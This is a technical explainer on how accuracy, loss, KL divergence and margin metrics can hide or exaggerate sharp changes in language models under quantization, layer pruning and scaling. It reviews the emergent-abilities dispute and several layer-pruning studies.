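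On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with four options per question, an 8-bit version of Yi-6B had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but 3.6% of its answers had flipped between right and wrong. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model lost 0.8 points of accuracy, with 5.7% flips. The reported figures imply that, out of every 1,000 questions, about 32 went from right to wrong, 24 went from wrong to right, and another 24 changed from one wrong answer to another. Flips were more common on GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths word problems, where an 8-bit version of the base Llama 2 70B lost 0.3 points of accuracy but flipped on 14% of the problems.

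The damage corrected almost as many answers as it spoiled, which Dutta and colleagues explain by how close the model's choices were. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the top option led the second by 0.76 in probability on average when the answer was right, but by only 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and 13% of them changed in the 4-bit version, compared with 5% of the right ones. About half of the wrong answers that changed became correct, more than the one-third expected by chance.

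Dutta and colleagues also ran an ablation, dropping layers from the end of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed. A plateau in accuracy can therefore mean that every margin is still well above zero, as in the additive example, or that margins are crossing zero in both directions. Counting flips distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't measure how much of a mechanism is gone, because the answers most likely to flip are those that were nearly tied before the ablation.

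The same kind of cancellation can occur with loss. Suppose a network chooses between two tokens on each of two items, and gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 both times. After an ablation, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4. The network now gets the second item wrong, but the average loss is still 0.51 because 0.9 × 0.4 equals 0.6 × 0.6.

Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend KL divergence, which compares the damaged network's output distribution with the intact one's. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the intact network's probability for a token and q is the damaged network's. The sum is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so a gain on one item can't cancel a loss on another. In the two-item example it averages 0.20. Across their models and quantization methods, KL divergence and flips gave almost the same ranking of damage on MMLU,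 with a rank correlation of 0.981.

They also added random noise to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 while KL divergence rose from 0 to 5.67 and the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61% to 22%. This demonstration is somewhat artificial, because the average loss would rise with the noise if the noisy values were converted back into probabilities that sum to one. A real network is therefore unlikely to show such constant perplexity.

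KL divergence prevents cancellation, but researchers usually average it over tokens too, so a large change on a few tokens can look the same as a small change on all of them. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 copies of 19 models that had been compressed or otherwise perturbed, in some cases by removing layers. The number of top choices that changed at a given KL divergence varied widely between models and texts. On GSM8K, where a few tokens carried most of the divergence, fewer choices changed than on ordinary text with the same KL divergence.

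Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, was a more direct guide. The share of tokens whose top choice changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases, although the ratio fell below one on code for two models. Neither measure shows whether a change was an improvement, and averaging either one can still make the loss of a rare ability look small.

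### Plotting one curve per item and per order

Keeping the individual curves requires no extra computation. With 100 items, 20 removal orders and 21 points on each curve, a researcher needs 42,000 scores whether or not they average them. The curves should show each item's margin, because a right-or-wrong score can only change abruptly.

A heat map for each removal order can show the per-item margins, with a row for each item, a column for each removal and a colour for the margin. If all the items share a bottleneck, every row changes colour at the column where the bottleneck is removed, which varies with the order. If each item depends on its own component, the rows change abruptly at different columns. If every component contributes additively to the logits for every item, the rows fade gradually. For general text, the equivalent is to plot the tokens that need the ability separately from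 the rest.

When there are too many curves to inspect, a researcher can use Hayes's method, which aligns the runs at the removal of a suspected bottleneck before averaging them. This preserves a step that the runs share. The alignment point must be chosen independently of the curves being averaged. Every noisy curve has a largest drop, so aligning each curve at its own largest drop would produce a step even from pure noise. If the researcher doesn't suspect a particular component beforehand, they can locate the drop using half of the items and measure its size on the other half.

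## What did the dispute over emergent abilities settle about metrics?

The dispute showed that a sharp curve under a pass-or-fail metric is not, by itself, evidence of a sharp change inside a network. Some transitions also appear under continuous metrics, so the dispute did not establish that the metric causes every sharp curve. It concerned abilities that language models gain with size, whereas an ablation curve tracks the abilities that one network loses. The scoring arithmetic is the same in both cases, but one premise of the argument about metrics has support only for models of increasing size.

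### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near the level of guessing up to a certain model size, then rise well above it. For example, on a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

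Accuracy can rise steeply with model size. In a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, cited by Berti and colleagues, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

Some of the apparent steepness comes from the horizontal axis, which is usually logarithmic. Suppose a score were proportional to the number of parameters and reached 100% at 175 billion. Models with 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters would then score 0.2%, 0.7% and 3.8%. On a logarithmic axis, the curve would look flat for a long stretch and then rise sharply, even though every parameter adds the same amount.

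Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric made the abilities appear to emerge suddenly. They measured the loss of the LaMDA models on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even at sizes where the usual score had not changed. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also had an elbow at the size where the score began to rise sharply.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes the metric as an incomplete explanation of emergence, partly because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require matching a long string exactly. But multiple-choice accuracy has its own threshold, so it can jump even when probabilities aren't multiplied across tokens.

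Their other reason was that the jump remained on three tasks when they used metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which compares short runs of words or tokens with a reference answer. But partial credit does not make a metric proportional to the number of correct tokens. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for runs of one to four tokens. If errors were independent and each token were right with probability p, those rates would be roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean would be p²·⁵. Exact match on a five-token answer would give p⁵, which distorts the curve in the same way but more strongly. BLEU could therefore exaggerate a jump, but it is unlikely to create a large one on its own.

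### Three tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden rises came mostly from how the models were scored. They assumed that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, and named three things that could make a smooth improvement look sudden. The metric may distort the per-token error rate, the test may have too few items to measure the low scores of small models, and the plot may include too few large models.

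Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The researchers scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model under exact match but improved gradually under edit distance.

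The next experiment still used exact match, but with more test problems. If each token is right with probability 0.3, a five-token answer is right only 0.24% of the time. A model with that accuracy would most likely score zero on 100 problems, and its expected number of right answers would reach ten only with about 4,100 problems. On the larger test, all four models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the power-of-L formula predicts.

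For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published BIG-Bench results, since outsiders could not access most of the other models. They used an emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical difference between one model and the next larger one. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities gave a similar result, with only 4 metrics appearing in it. Multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases on that list.

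The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all tasks used them, nearly all emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause. Rescoring the same outputs is better evidence, and Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA on tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

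Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that BIG-Bench offers many chances to find a sharp curve by accident. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations, not the roughly one million they report. A researcher who draws many ablation curves and selects the steepest runs the same risk.

For the third test, they deliberately made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. They trained small networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as size increased. But when they counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images, but seemed to improve suddenly when scored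 on whole sequences, with every image required to be right. A third type of network gave the same result on handwritten digits.

This experiment shows that a metric can produce a sharp curve from smooth improvement, but not how many of the published jumps arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are claiming only that previously reported emergent abilities may be a mirage, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

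### Is edit distance a fair measure of arithmetic?

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance measures how similar two strings look, not how close a model came to the right sum. Their example is 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is one token, the answer 2724 is only one token off, but it is wrong by 7,000. The first wrong answer in this table is theirs, and the other two show that the mismatch runs in both directions:

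| Answer given | Exact match | Token edit distance | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2724 | 0 | 1 | 7,000 |
| 9725 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9698 | 0 | 3 | 26 |

How much this matters depends on the metric's purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a metric that follows the per-token error rate almost linearly, so that the scoring itself doesn't bend the curve. Edit distance does this whether or not it reflects numerical size. But a model can lower its edit distance without learning to add, by learning that sums of four-digit numbers usually have four or five digits. A smooth curve under edit distance therefore shows that the output text became more like the correct text, and some of the early gain could come from format alone.

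In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) criticized edit distance on a different task, in which a model rearranges scrambled letters into a word. As training compute increased, exact match stayed flat and then rose sharply, while edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. Edit distance hardly separated easy words from hard ones and correlated only weakly with exact match. They tried a measure of similarity in meaning instead, which separated easy from hard words well but also correlated poorly with exact match.

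Berti and colleagues also dispute the result with the larger test set. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted it with accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look the same size as one from 1% to 10%. Berti and colleagues argue that the jump is still there, and they are right if it is measured in percentage points. However, under the independence formula the logarithm of exact match is −L × loss, so a logarithmic axis in effect plots the loss. The plot supports the claim that small models were already improving in a way that could have predicted the rise, but not the claim that accuracy itself rose gently.

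With only four models, neither side can say much about the exact shape of the curves. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, with no data in between. Berti and colleagues add that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular and that the claimed match with the mathematical model was not tested statistically.

They also call the cutoff for the emergence score too strict. They say Schaeffer and colleagues counted a combination as emergent only if it scored above 100. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score just 8.5, although most readers would see a jump. This objection weakens the count of 5 metrics out of 39, but not the similar count from Wei's hand-compiled list, which did not use the cutoff.

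### Transitions under continuous metrics

Some jumps remain even when researchers stop using pass-or-fail metrics, which is a more serious challenge. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on twelve datasets. When they plotted the test results against pre-training loss (the average loss on the general training text) instead of model size, the three models fell on nearly the same curve.

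On eight datasets, performance improved from the beginning. On the other four, which included MMLU and the Chinese exam set C-Eval, it stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and found the same threshold with both.

Du and colleagues argue that the improvement in Brier score before the tipping point was not progress on the task. On a test with four equally common answers, a model that gives option A a probability of 1 on every question has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 0.25 on every question scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve even when the model's output doesn't depend on the question, so Du and colleagues count only values below 0.75 as an improvement.

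They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. They infer that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, which would give guessing a score between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the task. On that reading, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smaller models improved smoothly because they became less overconfident. Wei and colleagues had found a similar pattern in losses on multiple-choice tasks. The losses on correct and incorrect options fell together, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, and diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose substantially.

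Softmax does not explain the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found in the probability of the correct option. When four options have equal logits, raising the correct one by 0.1 increases its probability from 25% to 26.9%, so a steady gain in the correct answer's logit would have been visible from the start. Either the logits were not moving towards the correct answers, or losses on some questions cancelled gains on others. Performance climbed gradually after the tipping point, so the evidence supports a definite starting point but not a sudden jump.

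Wu and Lo found signs that, below the emergence threshold, opposite trends on easy and hard questions roughly cancel in the average score. They tested 56 models on MMLU and divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models used more training computation, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. On one hard question, which asked where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics, smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the answer that would fit without the negation and 0.18 to the correct answer.

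Wu and Lo saw versions of this pattern on six tasks with emergent abilities, but not on three tasks where performance improved steadily. Some of the rise and fall could come from the sorting, because they ranked the questions by the scores of the models below the threshold and then plotted those same scores. Still, the flat stretch on MMLU may be another case where the average hides changes in individual questions.

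Their results also show that two continuous metrics can disagree. Both versions of their score take the negative squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option. In one version, they first rescale the probabilities of the available options to sum to one. In the other, they use the raw probability, so a model loses points for probability that it gives to tokens that aren't options at all. Here is how both behave for a model that can't tell four options apart but gradually learns to choose one of them:

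| Raw probability of each option | Rescaled probability | Score with rescaling | Score without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.56 | −0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.56 | −0.81 |
| 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.56 | −0.58 |

On the BIG-Bench arithmetic task, the rescaled score rose sharply past the threshold while the raw score rose smoothly, so the same models and questions can give a sharp or a smooth curve even if the researcher uses only continuous metrics. On MMLU, both scores rose sharply, and on a set of questions in Persian, both were smooth.

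Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and six co-authors returned to the subject in 2024 in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* According to Wu and Lo's summary, the raw probability of the correct answer tracked training compute more closely than the rescaled probability, which tracked it more closely than the Brier score. But Wu and Lo found that the rescaled version of their own score was the better guide to accuracy. So the metric that is easiest to extrapolate may not be the one that best reflects the ability being measured.

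### Differences between training runs

Later work shifted the argument from metrics to training. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026) in which models were trained to count and to add numbers written in reverse order. At each model size, some runs succeeded and others failed, although they differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. A curve with one run per size can therefore look sharp or smooth depending on which of those runs happened to succeed.

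Zhao and colleagues checked whether pass-or-fail scoring caused the split. They reset part of each of two small Qwen language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and trained them further with 80 seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. When these questions made up 10% or 20% of the mixture, the runs still formed more than one cluster under a continuous score based on per-token loss, and a statistical test found that this was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). In some cases, a cluster of poor runs was visible in the continuous score but not in accuracy.

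Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, who trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. Both transitions showed up in the loss on held-out text. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that sharp transitions appear only with pass-or-fail metrics.

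By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), also according to Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard. But these models differed in architecture, training data and later fine-tuning. If each family had a jump at a different size, the pooled curve would be smooth, just as averaging over removal orders smooths the collapse of a single bottleneck.

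Both sides of the dispute agree that pass-or-fail scores can hide improvement. Wei and colleagues accepted this from the start, and Du and colleagues treated continuous metrics as the proper test of their own claim. The two sides still disagree about whether improvement means producing text closer to the right answer, becoming less confident in wrong answers, or getting better at picking the right one. They also disagree about how many of the reported jumps would remain under a suitable continuous metric.

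Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whom Berti and colleagues follow, think that performance curves, whether smooth or sharp, cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. In their view, calling an ability emergent requires finding a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to every weight.

### How far the parallel with ablation goes

The same scoring arithmetic applies to ablation, because a metric depends only on the outputs and the correct answers. The objections also apply. For example, ablation could worsen a network's Brier score by making it overconfident, even if its accuracy was already at chance.

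The premise of smooth loss does not carry over to ablation. Schaeffer and colleagues could assume it because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls in a regular way, often as a power law, as researchers add parameters, data or computation. Wei and colleagues note that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. If the loss is known to be smooth, a jump in accuracy is a reason to suspect the metric.

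No law as well established as the scaling laws describes how a trained network's loss changes as researchers remove its components. The loss could rise steadily, or it could jump when they remove a bottleneck. A cliff in an accuracy-based ablation curve therefore has at least two plausible explanations, the choice of metric and a real jump in loss, and the scaling debate gives no reason to prefer the first. Assuming that the loss rises smoothly would mean assuming that there is no bottleneck, which is usually what the experiment is meant to test.

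Even as models grow, the loss on a particular task need not fall smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss on general text, which Du and colleagues point out is a different quantity from the loss on a particular task. The average can fall smoothly while the loss on a small class of tokens drops suddenly, as in Michaud and colleagues' experiment with 500 subtasks.

The two curves also differ in that each point on a scaling curve is a separately trained model, whereas the points on an ablation curve are one trained network with different parts removed. A small model learned to do without the extra components, but the remaining parts of an ablated network learned to work alongside the ones that are gone. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with several sequential steps might need a model with at least about as many layers as steps. Even if that were exactly true, a trained network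 with twice that many layers might still fail after losing half of them, since its steps might be spread over all of its layers.

Ablation has large practical advantages. Schaeffer and colleagues had only four points on each curve and could not add more, because OpenAI offered only four models. A network with 24 removable components gives 25 points for each removal order, and a researcher can test hundreds of orders without any training. If the network is openly available, the researcher can also save the logits and apply any metric afterwards, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not do for most of the models in BIG-Bench.

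A researcher can also vary the strength of an ablation by multiplying a component's output by a number between 1 and 0. In the miniature network, the margin is 1.0 after the removal of head A, and head B contributes 1.5 to it. If the researcher turns head B down gradually and the feedforward block's output stays the same, the margin falls in a straight line from 1.0 to −0.5. The answer changes from right to wrong when two thirds of head B's output is gone. With head A in place, the margin would start at 2.0 and end at 0.5, so the answer would never change. Turning head B down lowers the margin at the same rate in both cases, so whether and where accuracy jumps depends on the margin the other components supply.

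Testing hundreds of removal orders in one network does not show how much results vary between training runs, because that network came from a single seed. If runs can split into groups, as they did for Zhao and colleagues, another network with the same design and data might do the same task with a different internal structure and have a different ablation curve.

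## Do the cliffs seen when layers are removed survive a change of metric?

The best-known cliffs partly survive a change of metric. When researchers delete layers from a language model without retraining it, multiple-choice accuracy and loss on ordinary text both worsen sharply at about the same point, so the metric probably doesn't explain the whole drop. After retraining, accuracy still drops sharply but loss no longer jumps, though that comparison changes the test data as well as the metric. The flat stretch before the drop is less trustworthy, because other measures show answers and probabilities shifting while accuracy stays flat.

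### Deleting blocks of layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted increasingly large blocks of consecutive layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each block size, they deleted the block that changed the residual stream least and connected the layers on either side. They measured this change by angular distance, which is the angle between the last token's residual stream vectors before and after the block, divided by π. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular, and they averaged it over many texts. The chosen blocks were usually deep in the network, but blocks containing the last layer changed the stream most.

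They then healed the pruned models by briefly retraining them on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. In this step they trained small added matrices and left the original weights frozen.

As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU stayed close to the intact model's score and then fell steeply to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after removing about 45–55% of layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing let the models lose only slightly more layers before the fall. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the healed models' accuracy followed curves of the same shape.

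Gromov and colleagues also measured loss on held-out C4 text. After healing, loss rose slowly and linearly as more layers were removed, even over the range where accuracy collapsed. Without healing, it rose fairly sharply to the level of random guessing, at roughly the point where accuracy collapsed.

### Exam questions against web text

Gromov and colleagues note that the contrast after healing fits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't prove that the metric creates the cliff. They measured accuracy on exam questions and loss on web text, where an average over tokens can hide the loss of one ability. Healing also favours the smooth result, because it trains the network to lower its loss on C4 but not to answer MMLU questions, and the test then measures loss on more C4 text.

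Each healed point on the curve is also a separately retrained network, so the curve partly resembles a scaling curve, where smooth loss is expected. The unhealed points don't follow a single removal order either. Gromov and colleagues choose the block of layers separately for each size, so a 40% cut may keep layers that a 30% cut removed.

The unhealed curves are better evidence because those models were not trained on C4 after layers were removed. A token's loss rises faster as its margin shrinks, even if the damage grows steadily. But margins vary widely across tokens in ordinary text, so this speeding up should start at different points for different tokens, and averaging should smooth it out. A fairly sharp rise in average loss therefore suggests that predictions for many tokens fail at about the same point, which points to a disruption inside the network.

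Two further measurements would separate the effect of the metric from that of the data: the margin or probability of the correct option on the same MMLU questions, and the share of C4 tokens that the pruned network predicts correctly.

### Why is accuracy flat at first?

The intact 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 answers about 69% of MMLU questions correctly. If its margins follow a normal distribution, their mean is 0.5 standard deviations above zero, and an accuracy of 25% corresponds to a mean 0.67 standard deviations below zero. If pruning lowered every margin in equal steps between these two means, accuracy would fall to 46% by the halfway point, and the curve would be almost straight. Steady damage to normally distributed margins therefore can't explain the plateau.

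Other patterns could keep accuracy flat at first. A model that answers 59% of the questions correctly by a wide margin and guesses the rest also scores 69%, and its wide margins could shrink for a long time without changing an answer. Pruning could also shrink every margin by the same factor, which changes no answers at all. Or the margins could barely change at first and then collapse suddenly. Neither of the last two patterns alone fits the steady rise in flipped answers that Dutta and colleagues saw when they dropped the last layers of a smaller Llama 2 model.

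A pass-or-fail metric doesn't guarantee a plateau either. Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning lowered the same 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, where the model picks which of four endings fits a situation. HellaSwag and MMLU are both four-option tests scored by accuracy, so the difference between their curves must come from the questions and what the network needs to answer them.

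The shape also depends on which layers go. When Gromov and colleagues simply removed the deepest layers except the last, and didn't heal the model, MMLU accuracy decayed rapidly instead of staying flat. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, compared several ways of choosing the layers, each time removing 25% of them and then fine-tuning. These are their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model:

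| Layers removed | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 59% |
| The last ones | 63% | 40% |
| Those whose removal raises perplexity least | 34% | 49% |
| Those that change the residual stream least | 24% | 42% |
| Random ones | 23% | 29% |

Removing the last layers almost preserves MMLU accuracy, while removing layers chosen by the perplexity rule halves the MMLU score. On HellaSwag, however, removing the last layers does more harm. These models cannot be ranked on a single scale of damage. The share of layers removed is therefore a poor measure of dose, and a cliff at 25% or 45% depends on how the layers were chosen as well as on the network.

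### The margin on the same questions

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, provide part of the missing control. They calculate the margin using only the answer options, average it over multiple-choice questions, and call the result the decision margin. They also compute it after each layer using the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at that point.

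In the intact models, the decision margin was negative in the early layers and crossed zero at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues describe the crossing as abrupt and conclude that the network forms its decision in one narrow region.

These depth curves are also ablation curves, because applying the output matrix after layer 18 gives exactly the same logits as deleting every later layer. If the margin jumps with depth, as they describe, it also drops suddenly when layers are removed from the end. The margin is a continuous metric and the questions are the same, so this is the most direct evidence that such a cliff can survive the change of metric.

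But this removal order starts with the last layer, which Gromov and colleagues advise never removing. Later layers also normally process the middle layers' output before the output matrix is applied. Some of the jump could therefore come from the residual stream reaching a form that the output matrix can decode, rather than from the network computing the answer.

In their main pruning experiment, Shi and colleagues removed one layer at a time, always the one that changed the stream least. While they were removing layers after the crossing, the margin at the output could shrink but stayed positive. Once they had removed enough earlier layers, the margin was negative at every depth and accuracy collapsed. They say that in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B the final-layer margin "decreases monotonically" until it reaches a critical threshold. That description fits a gradual decline as well as a sudden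 drop, so it doesn't settle whether the cliff in this experiment comes from the metric.

Their procedure also lengthens the plateau by discarding paths on which accuracy drops early. If removing a layer lowers accuracy by more than a set amount, they abandon that path and restart from a different cut, so a layer removed earlier can return. Llama3-8B lacked layers 18 to 24 when seven layers were removed, but layers 18, 19 and 20 were back when eight were removed.

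### Zero is a threshold too

A gradual change can look like a switch between two states when it crosses zero, as any continuous curve that goes from negative to positive must. On a four-option question, a model whose scores are unrelated to the correct answer has a negative margin on average, because the correct option's score is compared with the highest of the other three. The margin could therefore improve for many layers before it reached zero.

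Another problem is that Shi and colleagues introduce the decision margin as a gap between probabilities but define it with logits. The two versions have the same sign on any single question, but their averages can have opposite signs. Suppose a model answers three two-option questions with logit margins of 1.2, 1.2 and −4.0, so it gets two right. Its mean logit margin is −0.53, but its mean probability gap is +0.04.

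This may have happened when they removed layers 17 and 18 from Llama3-8B. They report that the decision margin fell below zero, but the model still correctly answered 55% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%. They call this region a bottleneck, but if all the computation for the task passed through these two layers, accuracy should have fallen close to chance.

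Their results do suggest that neighbouring layers interact. Llama3-8B scored 82% on ARC-Challenge without layer 18, 83% without layer 19 and 66% without both. Suppose the intact model scores 85% and margins are normally distributed with a constant spread. Removing layer 18 then lowers the mean margin by 0.13 standard deviations, and removing layer 19 lowers it by 0.09. If the two effects added, accuracy without both layers would be 79%. The threshold alone can't easily explain the further drop of 13 points, and one layer may partly compensate for the absence of the other.

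Shi and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.96 between the layer where the margin crosses zero and the share of layers they can remove before performance collapses. The two should be closely related, because the crossing marks how many final layers can be removed before the mean margin turns negative, and their pruning order also removes mostly late layers. With only three models, the correlation may also largely reflect the difference between Qwen3-4B, which crosses late and collapses early, and the two Llama models.

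The crossing isn't a strict boundary, either. The fourth layer they removed from Qwen3-4B was layer 2, far before the crossing at layer 30, yet they classify the model with four layers removed as not collapsed.

A continuous metric can also miss a failure. Shi and colleagues found that with half the layers removed and accuracy at chance, the remaining hidden states still closely resembled those of deep layers in the intact model. A plot of that similarity would have shown little sign of the collapse in accuracy.

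### Removing only the attention blocks

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention blocks from five models and left the feedforward blocks in place. They removed the blocks one at a time, without retraining, and tested each model on eight datasets. Llama-3 8B shows how much the curves can differ when the network, the removals and the type of metric are all the same:

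| Attention blocks removed | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 82% | 52% |
| 4 | 82% | 82% | 56% |
| 8 | 81% | 82% | 62% |
| 12 | 78% | 80% | 40% |
| 16 | 56% | 81% | 35% |

As layers are removed, accuracy drops abruptly on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, and stays level on BoolQ. On TweetEval, which asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, accuracy rises by 10 points and then falls by 27.

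Tropeano and colleagues counted such reversals, requiring a change of at least five points in each direction. Datasets with short answer labels, often a single token, averaged at least one reversal, except for BoolQ. Datasets with longer labels had none. The researchers suggest that noise from pruning averages out over the tokens of a longer label.

Longer answers fail sooner under exact match. Likelihood scoring instead compares the total or average log-probability of each label, so one poorly predicted token doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. But the short labels mostly belong to sentiment tasks and the long ones to science questions. BoolQ is a question-answering task with a short label, and its accuracy was stable, so the type of task may matter more than label length.

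They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It often shifted considerably while accuracy stayed stable, so the probabilities were already changing during the plateau. But calibration error doesn't measure damage, because a model can lose confidence and accuracy together. In the Qwen models, calibration improved on sentiment tasks even as accuracy generally slipped.

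The kind of block also matters. Tropeano and colleagues cite experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) in which removing four feedforward blocks cut Mistral's MMLU accuracy from over 60% to under 30%, while removing 12 attention blocks left it above 60%. The metric and the questions were the same, so the difference must come from the network. But accuracy could still make a steady loss of margin look sudden, so the feedforward damage may not have been sudden.

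### Choosing an answer or writing one

MMLU accuracy can be measured in several ways. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, restoring each layer before removing the next. They scored each removal in three ways: by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, by comparing the probabilities of the tokens that continue the prompt, and by letting the model write text until it gave an answer.

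Under both likelihood methods, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring underestimates the fragility of pruned models.

The comparison shows that the choice of method can change which layers look important, even when the questions and the removals stay the same. A written answer can fail because the model has lost the knowledge, because an early mistake misled it, or because it never stated a readable choice. Comparing the options' probabilities avoids the last two problems, but ignores any probability the model gives to text that isn't an option. All three methods report accuracy, so the comparison doesn't test a continuous metric. It also has no cumulative ablation curve, and so no cliff to explain.

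*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the network's internals. Pruning disturbed the hidden representations and logits only slightly, and the probabilities of the answer options stayed stable, which explains why the pruned models could still answer multiple-choice questions. Generating text remained risky because slight changes in probabilities matter more when the model chooses from its whole vocabulary and each choice becomes part of the next input.

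When Gromov and colleagues had the pruned 70-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy still stayed fairly flat at first. The intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly. On GSM8K, which also required written reasoning, accuracy fell at once. Song and colleagues found that removing any one of several layers, including layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K accuracy, sometimes by 50 points or more. These drops could mean that a layer is indispensable, or that small errors accumulated over many tokens and spoiled the final answer. Measuring the loss on each token of a correct solution would help distinguish these explanations.

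### A verdict for each case

| Result | Does the drop survive a change of metric? |
|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues, before healing | Probably. Loss also rises fairly sharply at about the same cut, although on different text. |
| Gromov and colleagues, after healing | Undecided. The smooth loss comes from the kind of text used for healing, and the margin on MMLU is missing. |
| Shi and colleagues, layers removed from the end | Apparently. The mean logit margin changes abruptly, though some of this may reflect how readable the middle layers are. |
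| Shi and colleagues, one layer at a time | Undecided. The margin falls and turns negative, but a steady fall would fit their description too. |
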